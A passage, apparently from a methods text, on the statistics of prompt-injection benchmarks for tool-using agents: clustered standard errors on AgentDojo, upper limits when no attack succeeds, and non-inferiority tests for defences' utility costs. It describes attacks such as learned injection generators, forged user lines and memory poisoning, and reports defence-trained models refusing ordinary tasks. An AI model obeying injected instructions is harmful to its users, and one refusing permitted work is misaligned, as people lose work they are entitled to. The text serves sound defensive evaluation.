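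Han did test an interaction. Forging the user's line increased the odds of a breach 2.10 times as much with the strong label as with the weak one (95% interval 1.11 to 3.98, p = 0.022). The attacker's forgery therefore weakens the strong label's protection on average. The results for each agent program, with 100 runs per cell, are less uniform:

| Agent program | Effect of forgery, weak label (points) | Effect of forgery, strong label (points) | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
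|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +7 (p = 0.39) | +39 (p < 0.001) | 32 (14 to 50) |
| OpenClaw | +17 (p = 0.006) | −5 (p = 0.52) | −22 (−39 to −5) |
| Hermes | −1 (p = 1.00) | +18 (p = 0.015) | 19 (1 to 37) |

Forgery helped the attacker more with the strong label on Claude Code and Hermes, but more with the weak label on OpenClaw. The odds ratio of 2.10 averages effects that point in opposite directions, so a developer who uses OpenClaw shouldn't rely on it. The intervals in the last column are also somewhat uncertain because they treat all 100 runs in a cell as independent, although those runs come from only five models.

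## Many attacked cases from few tasks in AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, combines each of its 97 user tasks with several attacker tasks to make 949 attacked cases. Hundreds of these cases therefore share the same requests, files and tools. A significance test that treats them as independent gives p-values that are too small.

The user tasks belong to four suites. Each suite has its own attacker tasks, and the benchmark pairs every user task in a suite with every attacker task in it:

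| Suite | User tasks | Attacker tasks | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

The total of 949 cases comes from *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), which used the benchmark to test a new attack. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller version with 629 cases, 240 of them in the workspace suite. The 320 extra cases in the larger version correspond to eight more attacker tasks for each of the 40 workspace tasks.

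Cases from the same user task tend to succeed or fail together. For example, an agent that never opens the file containing the injected text will resist every attack on that task. In the workspace suite, a test that assumes independence treats these 14 outcomes as separate evidence, though they have one cause. The differences between two agents are also correlated within a task, because a defence that happens to suit the task may stop most of the attacks on it.

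### The design effect

Suppose a user task has m attacked cases. Let each case-by-case difference between the two agents have variance σ², and let any two differences from the same task have correlation r. The variance of their sum is m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Independent cases would give mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same information.

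AgentDojo has an average of 949/97 = 9.8 cases per user task. With an assumed correlation of 0.3 between cases from the same task, the design effect is 1 + 8.8 × 0.3 = 3.6, and the 949 cases carry as much information as about 260 independent ones. (The exact figure is nearer 230, because the large workspace clusters raise the design effect.) The true standard error is then 1.9 times the one calculated by assuming independence. A result reported as z = 3.0 and p = 0.003 would, after correction, have z = 1.6 and p of about 0.12. If there were no true difference, a nominal 5% test that assumes independence would give a false positive about 30% of the time.

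A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller measured how much clustering increases the standard error on three language benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large with clustering as without. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.28. For two reading tests with several questions about each passage, the ratios were 1.10 and 3.05, which imply correlations of roughly 0.1 and 0.5.

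These figures describe one model's scores. For a comparison of two agents, r is the correlation between the differences in their scores. This correlation can be lower, because subtracting one agent's score from the other's removes the effect of a task being equally easy to attack on both. It remains high if a defence works well on some tasks and badly on others.

Adding more attacks to the same tasks helps less and less. With r = 0.3, doubling the number of attacks per task would raise the effective number of cases from about 260 to 290, and no number of attacks could raise it above 97/0.3, or about 323. Doubling the number of user tasks, with the same number of attacks per task, would double the effective number of cases.

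Cases also share only 35 attacker tasks. Outcomes for the same attacker task may be correlated, since a goal that requires a long series of tool calls may fail whatever the user asked for. Each attacker task appears in an average of 27 cases, so a correlation of 0.1 between cases that share one gives a design effect of 3.6, the same as a correlation of 0.3 between cases that share a user task.

### Standard errors by task

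Researchers don't need to guess r if they have the result for every case. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences, which can be written as

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over tasks [ Σ over cases in the task (d − d̄) ]² )

where d is the difference for a case, d̄ is the mean difference and n is the number of cases. The formula adds up the deviations within each task before squaring them. If a task's deviations all have the same sign, they accumulate and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

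In the earlier example of 100 attacked cases, the attack succeeded only on the undefended agent in 20 cases and only on the defended agent in 8. Suppose the 100 cases come from ten user tasks with ten attacks each. For each task, we can subtract the number of cases in which the attack succeeded only on the defended agent from the number in which it succeeded only on the undefended agent. Suppose the ten differences are 6, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −2, which add up to 20 − 8 = 12.

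With a mean difference of 0.12, each task would have a result of 1.2 if all tasks were alike. The squared deviations from 1.2 add up to 69.6, so the clustered standard error is √69.6/100 = 0.083, compared with 0.052 before. The z-score falls to 1.44 and the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.15. The observed 12-point fall is unchanged, but most of it comes from three tasks, and another ten tasks might not include any like them. (With so few tasks even this p-value is somewhat too small.)

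To account for shared attacker tasks as well, researchers can calculate the variance once clustered by user task and once by attacker task, add the two, and subtract the ordinary variance because both include it.

The cluster bootstrap reaches a similar result by resampling. It works like the paired bootstrap that Sehwag and colleagues used, but draws whole tasks instead of individual cases. For AgentDojo, it draws 97 user tasks at random with replacement and includes all their cases each time they are drawn. The ordinary bootstrap, like the ordinary t-test, assumes that cases are independent. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for measures that have no convenient formula for the standard error.

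### A learned attack on 949 cases

Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject, a small language model that learns to write text that makes an injected instruction more likely to work. For each case, it can try up to 260 pieces of text on the agent. It learns from whether each attempt worked and from another model's judgment of which texts look most promising. The comparison pairs AutoInject with the best of six handwritten attack templates on the same agent:

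| Agent's model | Cases | User tasks | ASR, AutoInject | ASR, best template | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 949 | 97 | 58.0% | 23.6% | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 949 | 97 | 48.0% | 20.5% | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-5-nano | 949 | 97 | 11.5% | 1.6% | < 0.0001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 144 | 16 | 12.6% | 5.7% | 0.031 |

The McNemar test assumes that discordant pairs are independent, but cases that share a task are not. For the first three models, this hardly affects the conclusion. On GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded in 109 cases and the best template in about 15, so there were at most 124 discordant pairs and z was at least 94/√124 = 8.4. A design effect of 3.6 would lower z to 4.4. Even if all the cases in each task were perfectly correlated, the p-value would still be about 0.01.

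The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much weaker. The success rates correspond to 18 and 8 of the 144 banking cases, and the p-value matches an exact McNemar test with 14 discordant pairs in AutoInject's favour and 4 against. The plain z version of the test gives a smaller p-value of 0.018. But each banking task has nine cases, so a within-task correlation of 0.06 would raise even that p-value above 0.05. A correlation of 0.3 would raise it to about 0.20.

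In a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues gave a random search the same scoring method and number of attempts as AutoInject. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoInject succeeded in 12.6% of cases and the search in 7.6%, with p = 0.016. This p-value matches seven discordant pairs that all favour AutoInject, since 2/2⁷ is 0.0156. If those seven pairs came from only five user tasks, a sign-based test on tasks could not give a p-value below 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. Readers need to know how the discordant pairs are spread over tasks to judge such a result.

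Clustering is arguably irrelevant if the question is only whether AutoInject beats the templates on these exact cases. The tasks are then fixed, and the only randomness comes from each run. Chen and colleagues describe the outcomes this way, as independent trials with different probabilities of success. A small p-value is then evidence that AutoInject would beat the templates again on the same cases. But a claim that AutoInject is a stronger attack on agents in general also covers tasks outside the benchmark, and for that claim the number of tasks matters more than the number of cases.

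### Choosing the cluster

Changing the name of a tool can change the results of every case that uses it. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the ASR depends on such names. In Agent Security Bench, for example, it renames an attacker's tool from "DNSPoisoning" to "DNSConfiguration" but keeps the attack's goal and the scoring the same.

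That experiment had 540 runs for each set of names, from 36 attacker tools with five tasks per tool and three repetitions. Because each new name affects all 15 runs with that tool, Karamchandani and colleagues treated the tools as clusters and drew 10,000 cluster-bootstrap samples. On GPT-5-mini, the neutral names raised the ASR from 36.7% to 48.3%, an increase of 11.7 points with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 19.1. An unpaired calculation that treated all the runs as independent would have given a narrower interval, from about 5.8 to 17.5. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13.2 points (6.3 to 21.1). The effect is clear on both models even with the wider intervals, although its size is uncertain.

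On AgentDojo, they gave an ordinary tool a threatening name and tested GPT-4o-mini with the four attacker tasks that require that tool. The ASR changed by −0.5 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 2.5. They ran each of the 160 combinations of a user task and an attacker task five times per set of names, and treated each combination as a cluster. This keeps the repetitions together, but the combinations come from just 40 user tasks and four attacker tasks, so the interval is probably too narrow for a claim about other tasks. Four attacker tasks are also too few to represent attacks in general.

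Li and colleagues' statistical plan specifies clustering by task, so that whole tasks are resampled where several attacks share one. Their defence, PACE, checks whether the user's request authorises each tool call immediately before the call runs. For paired comparisons, the plan specifies exact McNemar tests with a Holm correction. But the main results are point estimates without intervals, and Li and colleagues say they claim no statistical significance for them. Some differences are too large to need a test. On AgentDojo with Qwen-3.8-27B, for example, the ASR for the most successful attack fell from 48.0% to zero.

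They also report that PACE had the lowest ASR of any defence in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. In this count, a lead of a fraction of a point matters as much as a lead of 40 points. The count also can't replace a significance test, since many of the comparisons share cases.

Clustering has little effect on the estimated difference, but the choice of weights can change it. The workspace suite supplies 59% of AgentDojo's cases and only 41% of its user tasks, so an average over cases gives it more weight than an average over tasks. *GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of average for a system that learns to detect new kinds of attack without forgetting old ones. The system was 13.1 points more accurate than a standard method when every case had equal weight, and 9.1 points more accurate when every group of related cases had equal weight.

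The work of Song and colleagues also shows a limit of cluster intervals. They built a detector for attacks spread over several of an agent's actions and compared it with a simpler detector on 232 cases built from 58 original scenarios, called base cases. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher risk score than a random harmless case. Their detector's AUROC was 5.3 points higher, and a bootstrap that resampled base cases gave an interval from 2.0 to 9.1.

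They then tested both detectors, without further training, on 47 newly generated base cases. This time their detector was behind by 6.0 points, with an interval from −11.5 to −0.01, which doesn't overlap the earlier interval. A cluster bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary over more base cases from the same source. The new cases may have differed from the old ones in ways that resampling the old ones couldn't show, so performance on new tasks is stronger evidence than any interval calculated from old ones.

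### Repeated attempts are not new cases

Running each of 100 cases ten times gives 1,000 outcomes, but still only 100 cases. Miller warns against calculating a standard error from all the outcomes together, which gives a wrong result because answers to the same question are not independent. He recommends averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages.

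Repetition still helps because it reduces the variance from randomness in the model's answers, though not the variance from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two attempts per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Wrongly treating the attempts as separate questions would make the variance appear to fall by three-quarters with four attempts and to approach zero with many.

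Repeated runs can also make a result about very few cases statistically significant. Chen and colleagues developed AutoInject attacks on some AgentDojo cases and tested them on eight combinations of user and attacker tasks from all four suites. They tested RL-Hammer, a rival attack trained on 114 banking cases, on the same combinations. On GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer succeeded 25% of the time and AutoInject 10%, with p below 0.05 in a test that compared whole runs.

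RL-Hammer's 25% came from the same two of the eight cases in each of three runs. Both were from the banking suite, on which it had trained, and Chen and colleagues attribute the result to them. The p-value is good evidence that RL-Hammer would win again on these eight cases, but it doesn't show that RL-Hammer is better on new tasks. The same caution applies to AutoInject's significant wins on other models, which come from the same eight cases.

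### No successful attacks

A defence that stops every attack in a test has an observed ASR of zero, but its true ASR may be higher. The usual 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails here because when the observed rate p̂ is zero, the standard error is zero too, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap also fail, because they estimate uncertainty from variation in the outcomes, and these outcomes are all the same.

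When no attack succeeds, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the true ASR. If the true ASR is p and the n cases are independent, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is approximately 3/n. A higher ASR would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

A Wilson interval also works for rates above zero. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from p and not from the observed rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

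[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If there are no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or 3.84/(n + 3.84). This upper limit is slightly higher than the one from the rule of three because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error on each side.

Wilson intervals also work better when few attacks succeed. Chen and colleagues tested several attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, using 32 difficult AgentDojo cases. One attack template succeeded once, for an ASR of 3.1%. The usual formula gives an interval from −2.9% to 9.2%, although an ASR can't be negative, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 15.7%. The other five templates never succeeded, and their Wilson intervals run from 0% to 10.7%. Because 32 cases are too few to rule out an ASR of 10%, these results don't establish Chen and colleagues'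 claim that the model "completely neutralizes" the template attacks.

In *SecureGARD*, Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026) also report no successful attacks, in a much larger test. Their defence compares each tool call with a formal description of what the action requires, and blocks or delays calls that don't meet it. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 27.3% of AgentDojo cases without a defence and in none of 477 with SecureGARD. They also ran AgentDojo with four random seeds and describe the outcome as consistent. If no attack succeeded with any seed, and each seed covered the same 477 cases, there were no successes in 1,908 runs.

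The upper limit depends on what counts as independent. Xiong and colleagues set aside half of the user tasks for testing, and 477 is about half of 949, so the 477 cases probably come from about 49 tasks.

| Independent unit | Number | Upper limit, rule of three | Upper limit, Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1,908 | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Case | 477 | 0.63% | 0.80% |
| User task | about 49 | 6.1% | 7.3% |

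(With all 97 user tasks, the rule of three would give 3.1%.) The limit for runs is too low, because four runs of one case differ only in the model's randomness. The limit for user tasks is too high unless all the attacks on a task always succeed or fail together. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the effective number of cases to about 130 and give a limit of about 2.3%. The correlation can't be estimated from the 477 zeros, but the undefended agent's results on the same cases could give a rough guide.

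Xiong and colleagues already apply this reasoning elsewhere in their work. SecureGARD learns some rules from earlier runs, and each of these rules needs support from several user tasks. Repeated runs of one task count as a single piece of evidence.

Their detailed records show that some attacks made partial progress, which is a further reason not to treat the ASR as exactly zero. In 38 of the 477 attacked runs, the agent proposed an action that served the attacker's goal, and in 26 runs such an action was carried out. None of these runs completed the attack, so the official score is zero.

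Xiong and colleagues also tested the defence with parts removed. The ASR rose to 0.21% without the part that tracks verified facts, which they take as a sign that this part is important for security. But this is one successful attack in 477 cases, and one discordant pair gives an exact McNemar p-value of 1. The ASR rose to 1.7%, or eight attacks, without the check that actions serve the user's goal. The p-value would be 0.008 if those eight cases were independent, but the evidence would be much weaker if they came from two or three user tasks.

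Li and colleagues evaluated PACE against an attacker who could try repeatedly, which is a harder test than a single attempt. They chose 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker wanted something that the user's request didn't authorise. For each case, a language model made up to 50 attempts to find a working attack, using information about how the defence had responded. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE, where the Wilson interval for the success rate was 0% to 11.4%.

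Li and colleagues rightly count 30 cases, not the 1,500 attempts they would have at 50 failures per case. Treating the attempts as independent would have lowered the upper limit to about 0.3%. Counting by case also suits the threat better, because the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 39% of the time.

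All these limits apply only to further attacks of the same kind. Five of the six templates never worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, but AutoInject succeeded in 7 of the same 32 cases, or 21.9%, with a Wilson interval from 11.0% to 38.8%. Testing more cases with the same templates would have lowered the upper limit on their ASR without revealing this weakness.

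## Whether memory-poisoning defences cost anything when there is no attack

An agent is seldom under attack, so a defence's side effects fall mostly on ordinary work. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text that an agent stores in its memory and later retrieves as fact. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how defences against memory poisoning affect accuracy when there is no attack. It found no statistically significant loss from any of them, but it could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points.

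### Four defences and five conversations

Bhowmik's agent reads a long conversation one turn at a time, while a language model picks out facts worth remembering and stores them. To answer a question later, the agent retrieves the ten most similar memories and passes them to the same model. The conversations contain no attacks, so everything a defence blocks is a false alarm. Bhowmik tested four simple defences, separately and all together:

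- Sanitization searches each turn for eight patterns typical of injected instructions.
- Provenance checking blocks turns that did not come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks the language model whether each turn is suspicious.
- The reranker asks the model whether to trust each retrieved memory, without showing it the question or the original turn.

The conversations come from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long dialogues with questions about them. Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of five conversations and kept 255 questions. Of these, 200 test what the agent remembers. The other 55 ask about things the conversation does not support, so the agent should decline to answer. No defence had a detectable effect on those 55 questions.

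Each condition ran three times, and an answer counted as correct if it was correct in at least two runs. Bhowmik then subtracted the undefended agent's accuracy from the defended agent's within each conversation, and averaged the five differences with equal weight. These are the results for the 200 memory questions:

| Defence | False alarms | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Extra tokens |
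|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | None | +0.7 | Includes zero | 0% |
| Provenance checking | None | +0.8 | Includes zero | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 | 0.4 to 9.1 | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 2.2% of memories judged | +0.6 | −2.6 to 3.8 | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 | 0.1 to 9.4 | 4.5% |

### Three analyses of one gain

Bhowmik analysed every comparison in three ways, and the results disagree about anomaly detection. The bootstrap interval excludes zero, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.15 and a sign-flip test gives p = 0.125. The published accuracies, averages and p-values are enough to reconstruct the data behind them:

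| Conversation | Questions | Turn blocked | Net questions gained | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-26 | 66 | Yes | 1 | +1.5 |
| conv-30 | 38 | Yes | 3 | +7.9 |
| conv-41 | 25 | Yes | 2 | +8.0 |
| conv-42 | 33 | No | 2 | +6.1 |
| conv-43 | 38 | No | 0 | 0.0 |

The stratified bootstrap resamples questions within each conversation, so every sample contains the same five conversations. Its interval therefore estimates how much the result would vary with different questions about these conversations, but not how much it would vary with different conversations.

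The McNemar test pools all 200 questions and gives each the same weight. Its p-value is consistent with 16 questions that only the defended agent answered correctly and 8 that only the undefended agent did, a gain of 8/200, or 4.0 points. The gain is 4.7 points when each conversation has equal weight, because one question then moves the average by 0.8 points in conv-41 but only 0.3 points in conv-26. Bhowmik chose the exact test because the comparisons had only 5 to 26 discordant pairs. The test treats questions about the same conversation as independent, although they share a memory store. Clustered standard errors address this problem.

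The sign-flip test avoids this assumption by using the conversation as its unit. If a defence has no effect, each conversation's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. The test calculates the mean difference for every pattern, and the p-value is the share of patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

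For anomaly detection, a sign pattern gives a mean as far from zero as the observed mean only when the four non-zero differences are all positive or all negative. The difference for conv-43 is zero, so flipping its sign doesn't change the mean, and four of the 32 sign patterns meet this condition. The p-value is therefore 0.125, which matches the published value.

### Why five conversations can't reach 5%

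Like the Wilcoxon test on five pairs, the sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, because two of the 32 sign patterns, all positive and all negative, are always at least as extreme as the data. Even a defence that lowered accuracy by 50 points in every conversation would not produce a significant result at the 5% level. Because of this minimum, which Bhowmik points out, the sign-flip results don't show that the defences are harmless.

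With six conversations the test could reach significance at the 5% level, and with all ten in LoCoMo the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.002. Bhowmik used five to keep the experiment affordable. But running five conversations three times each takes 15 runs per condition, while running all ten once would take only ten. The ten-run design could not have measured variation between runs, but its test could have reached significance.

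A paired t-test on the five differences has no such minimum p-value, and gives p of about 0.048 for anomaly detection. With so few values, however, it relies heavily on the differences being normally distributed. The sign-flip test only needs them to be symmetric around zero, but *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) explains that with few clusters the symmetry must be exact. It is exact if the defence has no effect at all, because the two agents are then interchangeable.

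A small sample of tasks can leave it unclear whether a defence reduces performance. In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) ran an agent on 15 customer-service tasks with and without a filter that blocks tool calls predicted to fail. With one model, the agent completed three tasks without the filter and one with it. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.5, and Shihab and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

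Bhowmik doesn't count anomaly detection's 4.7-point gain as a benefit, because the agents with and without it answer from different memory stores, which none of the three tests accounts for. Blocking a turn changes the memories that the agent extracts afterwards, but stores can also differ by chance. Provenance checking never blocked anything, yet accuracy in conv-42 was 9.1 points higher with it than without. Anomaly detection blocked nothing in conv-42 either, so its 6.1-point gain there must also be noise. The bootstrap resamples questions but holds each store fixed, so its interval is too narrow. Repeating the runs helped little in the three conversations where a turn was blocked, because the repeats were nearly identical.

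### What "no detectable cost" means

The reranker's p-value of 0.75 comes from only ten discordant pairs, four lost and six gained. Its interval runs from −2.6 to 3.8 points, so the data are compatible with a modest loss, a modest gain or no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call misreading such a result as "no effect" one of the most widespread errors in science.

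Bhowmik avoids this mistake by reporting that no defence caused a detectable loss, giving the half-widths of the intervals (2.4 to 4.6 points), and warning that losses of one or two points would be hard to detect. This is much better than claiming there was no loss, but a reader could still overestimate the study's sensitivity, because it would detect a true loss as large as the half-width only about half the time. The smallest loss it could detect with 80% power is about 1.4 times the half-width, or 3.4 to 6.6 points. If the reranker caused a true loss of 2 points, the study would have found a significant difference about one time in four.

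Other measurements in the study suggest that the reranker does some harm. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. An annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories and found only two whose content justified dropping them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the undefended agent answered correctly while the defended one did not. Accuracy barely changed because the agent could usually answer without the missing memory. Dropping memories might matter more in tasks where a fact appears in only one of them.

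### Testing whether a loss is acceptable

An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that the defence costs nothing, and a small study will usually fail to reject it. A non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that the defence costs too much, so the researcher needs good data to reject it. Let δ be the true change in clean utility (defended minus undefended) and m the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would still be acceptable. The hypotheses are

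null: δ ≤ −m
alternative: δ > −m

and the test statistic is

z = (observed change + m) / standard error

At the 5% level, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis if z is above 1.645. The test is one-sided because only a loss would count against the defence.

An equivalence test also guards against a large change in the other direction. The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists. It adds a second null hypothesis, δ ≥ m, which researchers reject if (observed change − m) / standard error is below −1.645. They can claim equivalence only if they reject both null hypotheses. For a defence, non-inferiority is usually enough, because it isn't a problem if the agent gets more work done.

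Suppose a defence lowers clean utility by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −4 to +2. The standard error is 3/1.96, or 1.53 points. The ordinary test gives p of about 0.51, so the loss is not significant. The non-inferiority test gives different answers for different margins:

| Margin | z | One-sided p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | (−1 + 5)/1.53 = 2.61 | 0.005 | The loss is smaller than 5 points |
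| 3 points | (−1 + 3)/1.53 = 1.31 | 0.10 | The loss may be 3 points or more |

The 95% interval leads to the same conclusions without any calculation. Its lower end, −4, is above −5 but below −3, so the defence passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3. A one-sided test at the 5% level actually corresponds to a 90% interval, here −3.5 to +1.5, so using the 95% interval makes the test stricter. Failing with a margin of 3 means only that the study can't rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

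Significance and acceptability are separate questions, so all four combinations can occur. With a margin of 5 points:

| 95% interval for the change | Significant loss? | Loss shown to be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to +2 | No | Yes |
| −8 to +2 | No | No |
| −4 to −1 | Yes | Yes |
| −9 to −2 | Yes | No |

The result in the third row is common in large samples, though it may look contradictory. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses an equivalence margin of 10 points between the two languages. Four models showed significant differences in McNemar tests, but each difference was 4.8 points or less, which is within the margin.

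The number of cases required depends on how often the two agents disagree. Amogh Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for paired yes-or-no outcomes. If the true difference is zero and a share p_d of the pairs is discordant, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

n = p_d × (1.645 + 0.842)² / m²

The reranker had 10 discordant pairs in 200, so p_d is 0.05. A margin of 5 points then requires about 124 questions, a margin of 3 requires 344 and a margin of 2 requires 773. Bhowmik's 200 questions are enough only for the first. These figures assume independent questions and are minimums, because a defence with a small true loss is closer to the margin. With a true loss of 1 point and a margin of 2, the requirement is four times as large. (Singh uses the formula for equivalence as well, but there both tests have to succeed. By Lakens's formula, 1.282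 replaces 0.842 and the sample has to be about 39% larger.)

### Who sets the margin, and when

Whoever bears the losses has to decide how much utility to give up for security, because no statistical rule determines it. The decision depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. For example, if one task in 1,000 is attacked, the defence lowers the attack success rate by 30 percentage points, and a successful attack does as much harm as 100 failed tasks, then the defence prevents harm equal to 0.001 × 0.30 × 100 = 0.03 failed tasks per task. It therefore breaks even if it lowers the success rate on clean tasks by about 3 percentage points. With ten times as many attacks, the break-even loss would be about 30 points.

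Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have enough power to detect. This makes less sense for a defence, because a small study would then have a wide margin, even though the amount of work users lose doesn't depend on how many questions the study included.

Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to pass. In the example above, a researcher who saw the interval first could choose a margin of 5 points and never mention 3. Medical trials state the margin in their protocol. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower antibiotic doses for children with pneumonia, where the margin was 8 points and the 90% interval ran from −3.8 to 3.9.

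AI researchers rarely specify in advance how large a drop in performance they would consider negligible. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found that none came with a numerical margin set in advance. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for agents, lowered success on harmless tasks by 6.5%, which the paper calls "only a small reduction". Operators would disagree about whether that is small, but the description would be more convincing if the researchers had defined "small" beforehand.

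Researchers who didn't set a margin can still report the largest loss compatible with their data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits "exclusion bounds" and says they are not declarations of equivalence. *PRISM* (2026) tests a margin of 7 points that a reviewer suggested after the results were known, and labels the analysis exploratory. Bhowmik's data rule out a loss of more than about 2.6 points from the reranker, but only for further questions about these five conversations.

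### Large losses from defence training

Defences can also harm performance so much when there is no attack that the choice of significance test hardly matters. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) studied models trained to resist prompt injection. StruQ trains a model to separate instructions from data with special delimiters, and SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses over ones that obey an injected instruction. Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of SecAlign.

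Li and Zhao gave the agents AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with no real attack and a limit of ten steps. The condition was not entirely clean, because they added phrases that resemble attacks to about 30% of the tool outputs. They say that they used Fisher's exact test (an unpaired test for yes-or-no outcomes) and Wilson intervals, but print no p-values or intervals. The intervals below are approximate and treat the two agents' results as independent:

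| Model | Defence | Tasks completed | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 84 (86.6%) | | |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 78 (80.4%) | −6.2 | −16.6 to 4.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 62 (63.9%) | −22.7 | −34.4 to −11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 83 (85.6%) | −1.0 | −10.8 to 8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 49 (50.5%) | | |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 14 (14.4%) | −36.1 | −48.2 to −23.9 |
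| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 1 (1.0%) | −49.5 | −59.6 to −39.3 |

Three of the five losses are clearly not due to chance. For SecAlign on Llama, even the least favourable pairing of task results (35 lost and 13 gained) gives an exact McNemar p-value of about 0.002. The attack-like phrases can't fully explain this loss, because SecAlign made the Llama agent refuse at the first step, before it had seen any tool output, in 47.4% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for the undefended agent. The agent software then prompted it to try again, but it often kept refusing until it ran out of steps.

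For StruQ on Llama, the missing paired data could change whether the result is significant. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.33. The McNemar p-value would be 0.031 if the defended agent lost six tasks and gained none, but about 0.38 if it lost 19 and gained 13.

Meta SecAlign's loss of one task does not rule out a larger effect, since the interval extends to a loss of almost 11 points. The comparison also mixes two models, because the defended agent runs on Llama-3.1 and the undefended one on Llama-3. An earlier version of *The Price of Safety* had a similar problem. It reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points (interval −9.0 to −0.05), but the reranker's agent used a different model from the baseline. When Bhowmik changed only the model, with no defence, accuracy fell by 2.9 points. That estimate is imprecise too (−6.9 to 0.8), but Bhowmik withdrew the original claim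 because of it.

Li and Zhao's completion rate may also not match their definition. They define completion as finishing with a correct result, but the completion and timeout rates add up to 100% for every agent. Either no agent ever finished with a wrong answer, which is unlikely for models this small, or the rate counts every task that ended before the step limit.

Large losses are not inevitable. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports clean utility on AgentDojo of 92.78% with its defence and 93.81% without, on the newer model Qwen3.6-27B. This is a difference of one task in 97. It shows that the loss is below 5 points only if there are few discordant pairs (tasks that the agent completed either only with the defence or only without it), and their number can't be worked out from the two percentages. The 95% interval would end at about −4.5 points if the defended agent lost two tasks and gained one, but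 at about −5.6 points, which is past the 5-point limit, if it lost three and gained two.

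## The same agent run with different seeds on Agent Security Bench

Researchers usually compare one run of a defended agent with one run of an undefended agent, but two runs of the same agent can give different results. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran the same agents on the same attacked cases and changed only a random number that Python draws when it starts. For one agent, this reversed the outcome of up to 17% of the cases. Most of these changes cancelled out, so its ASR moved by no more than 5 points, but many defences have effects no larger than that.

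### Three tools in a random order

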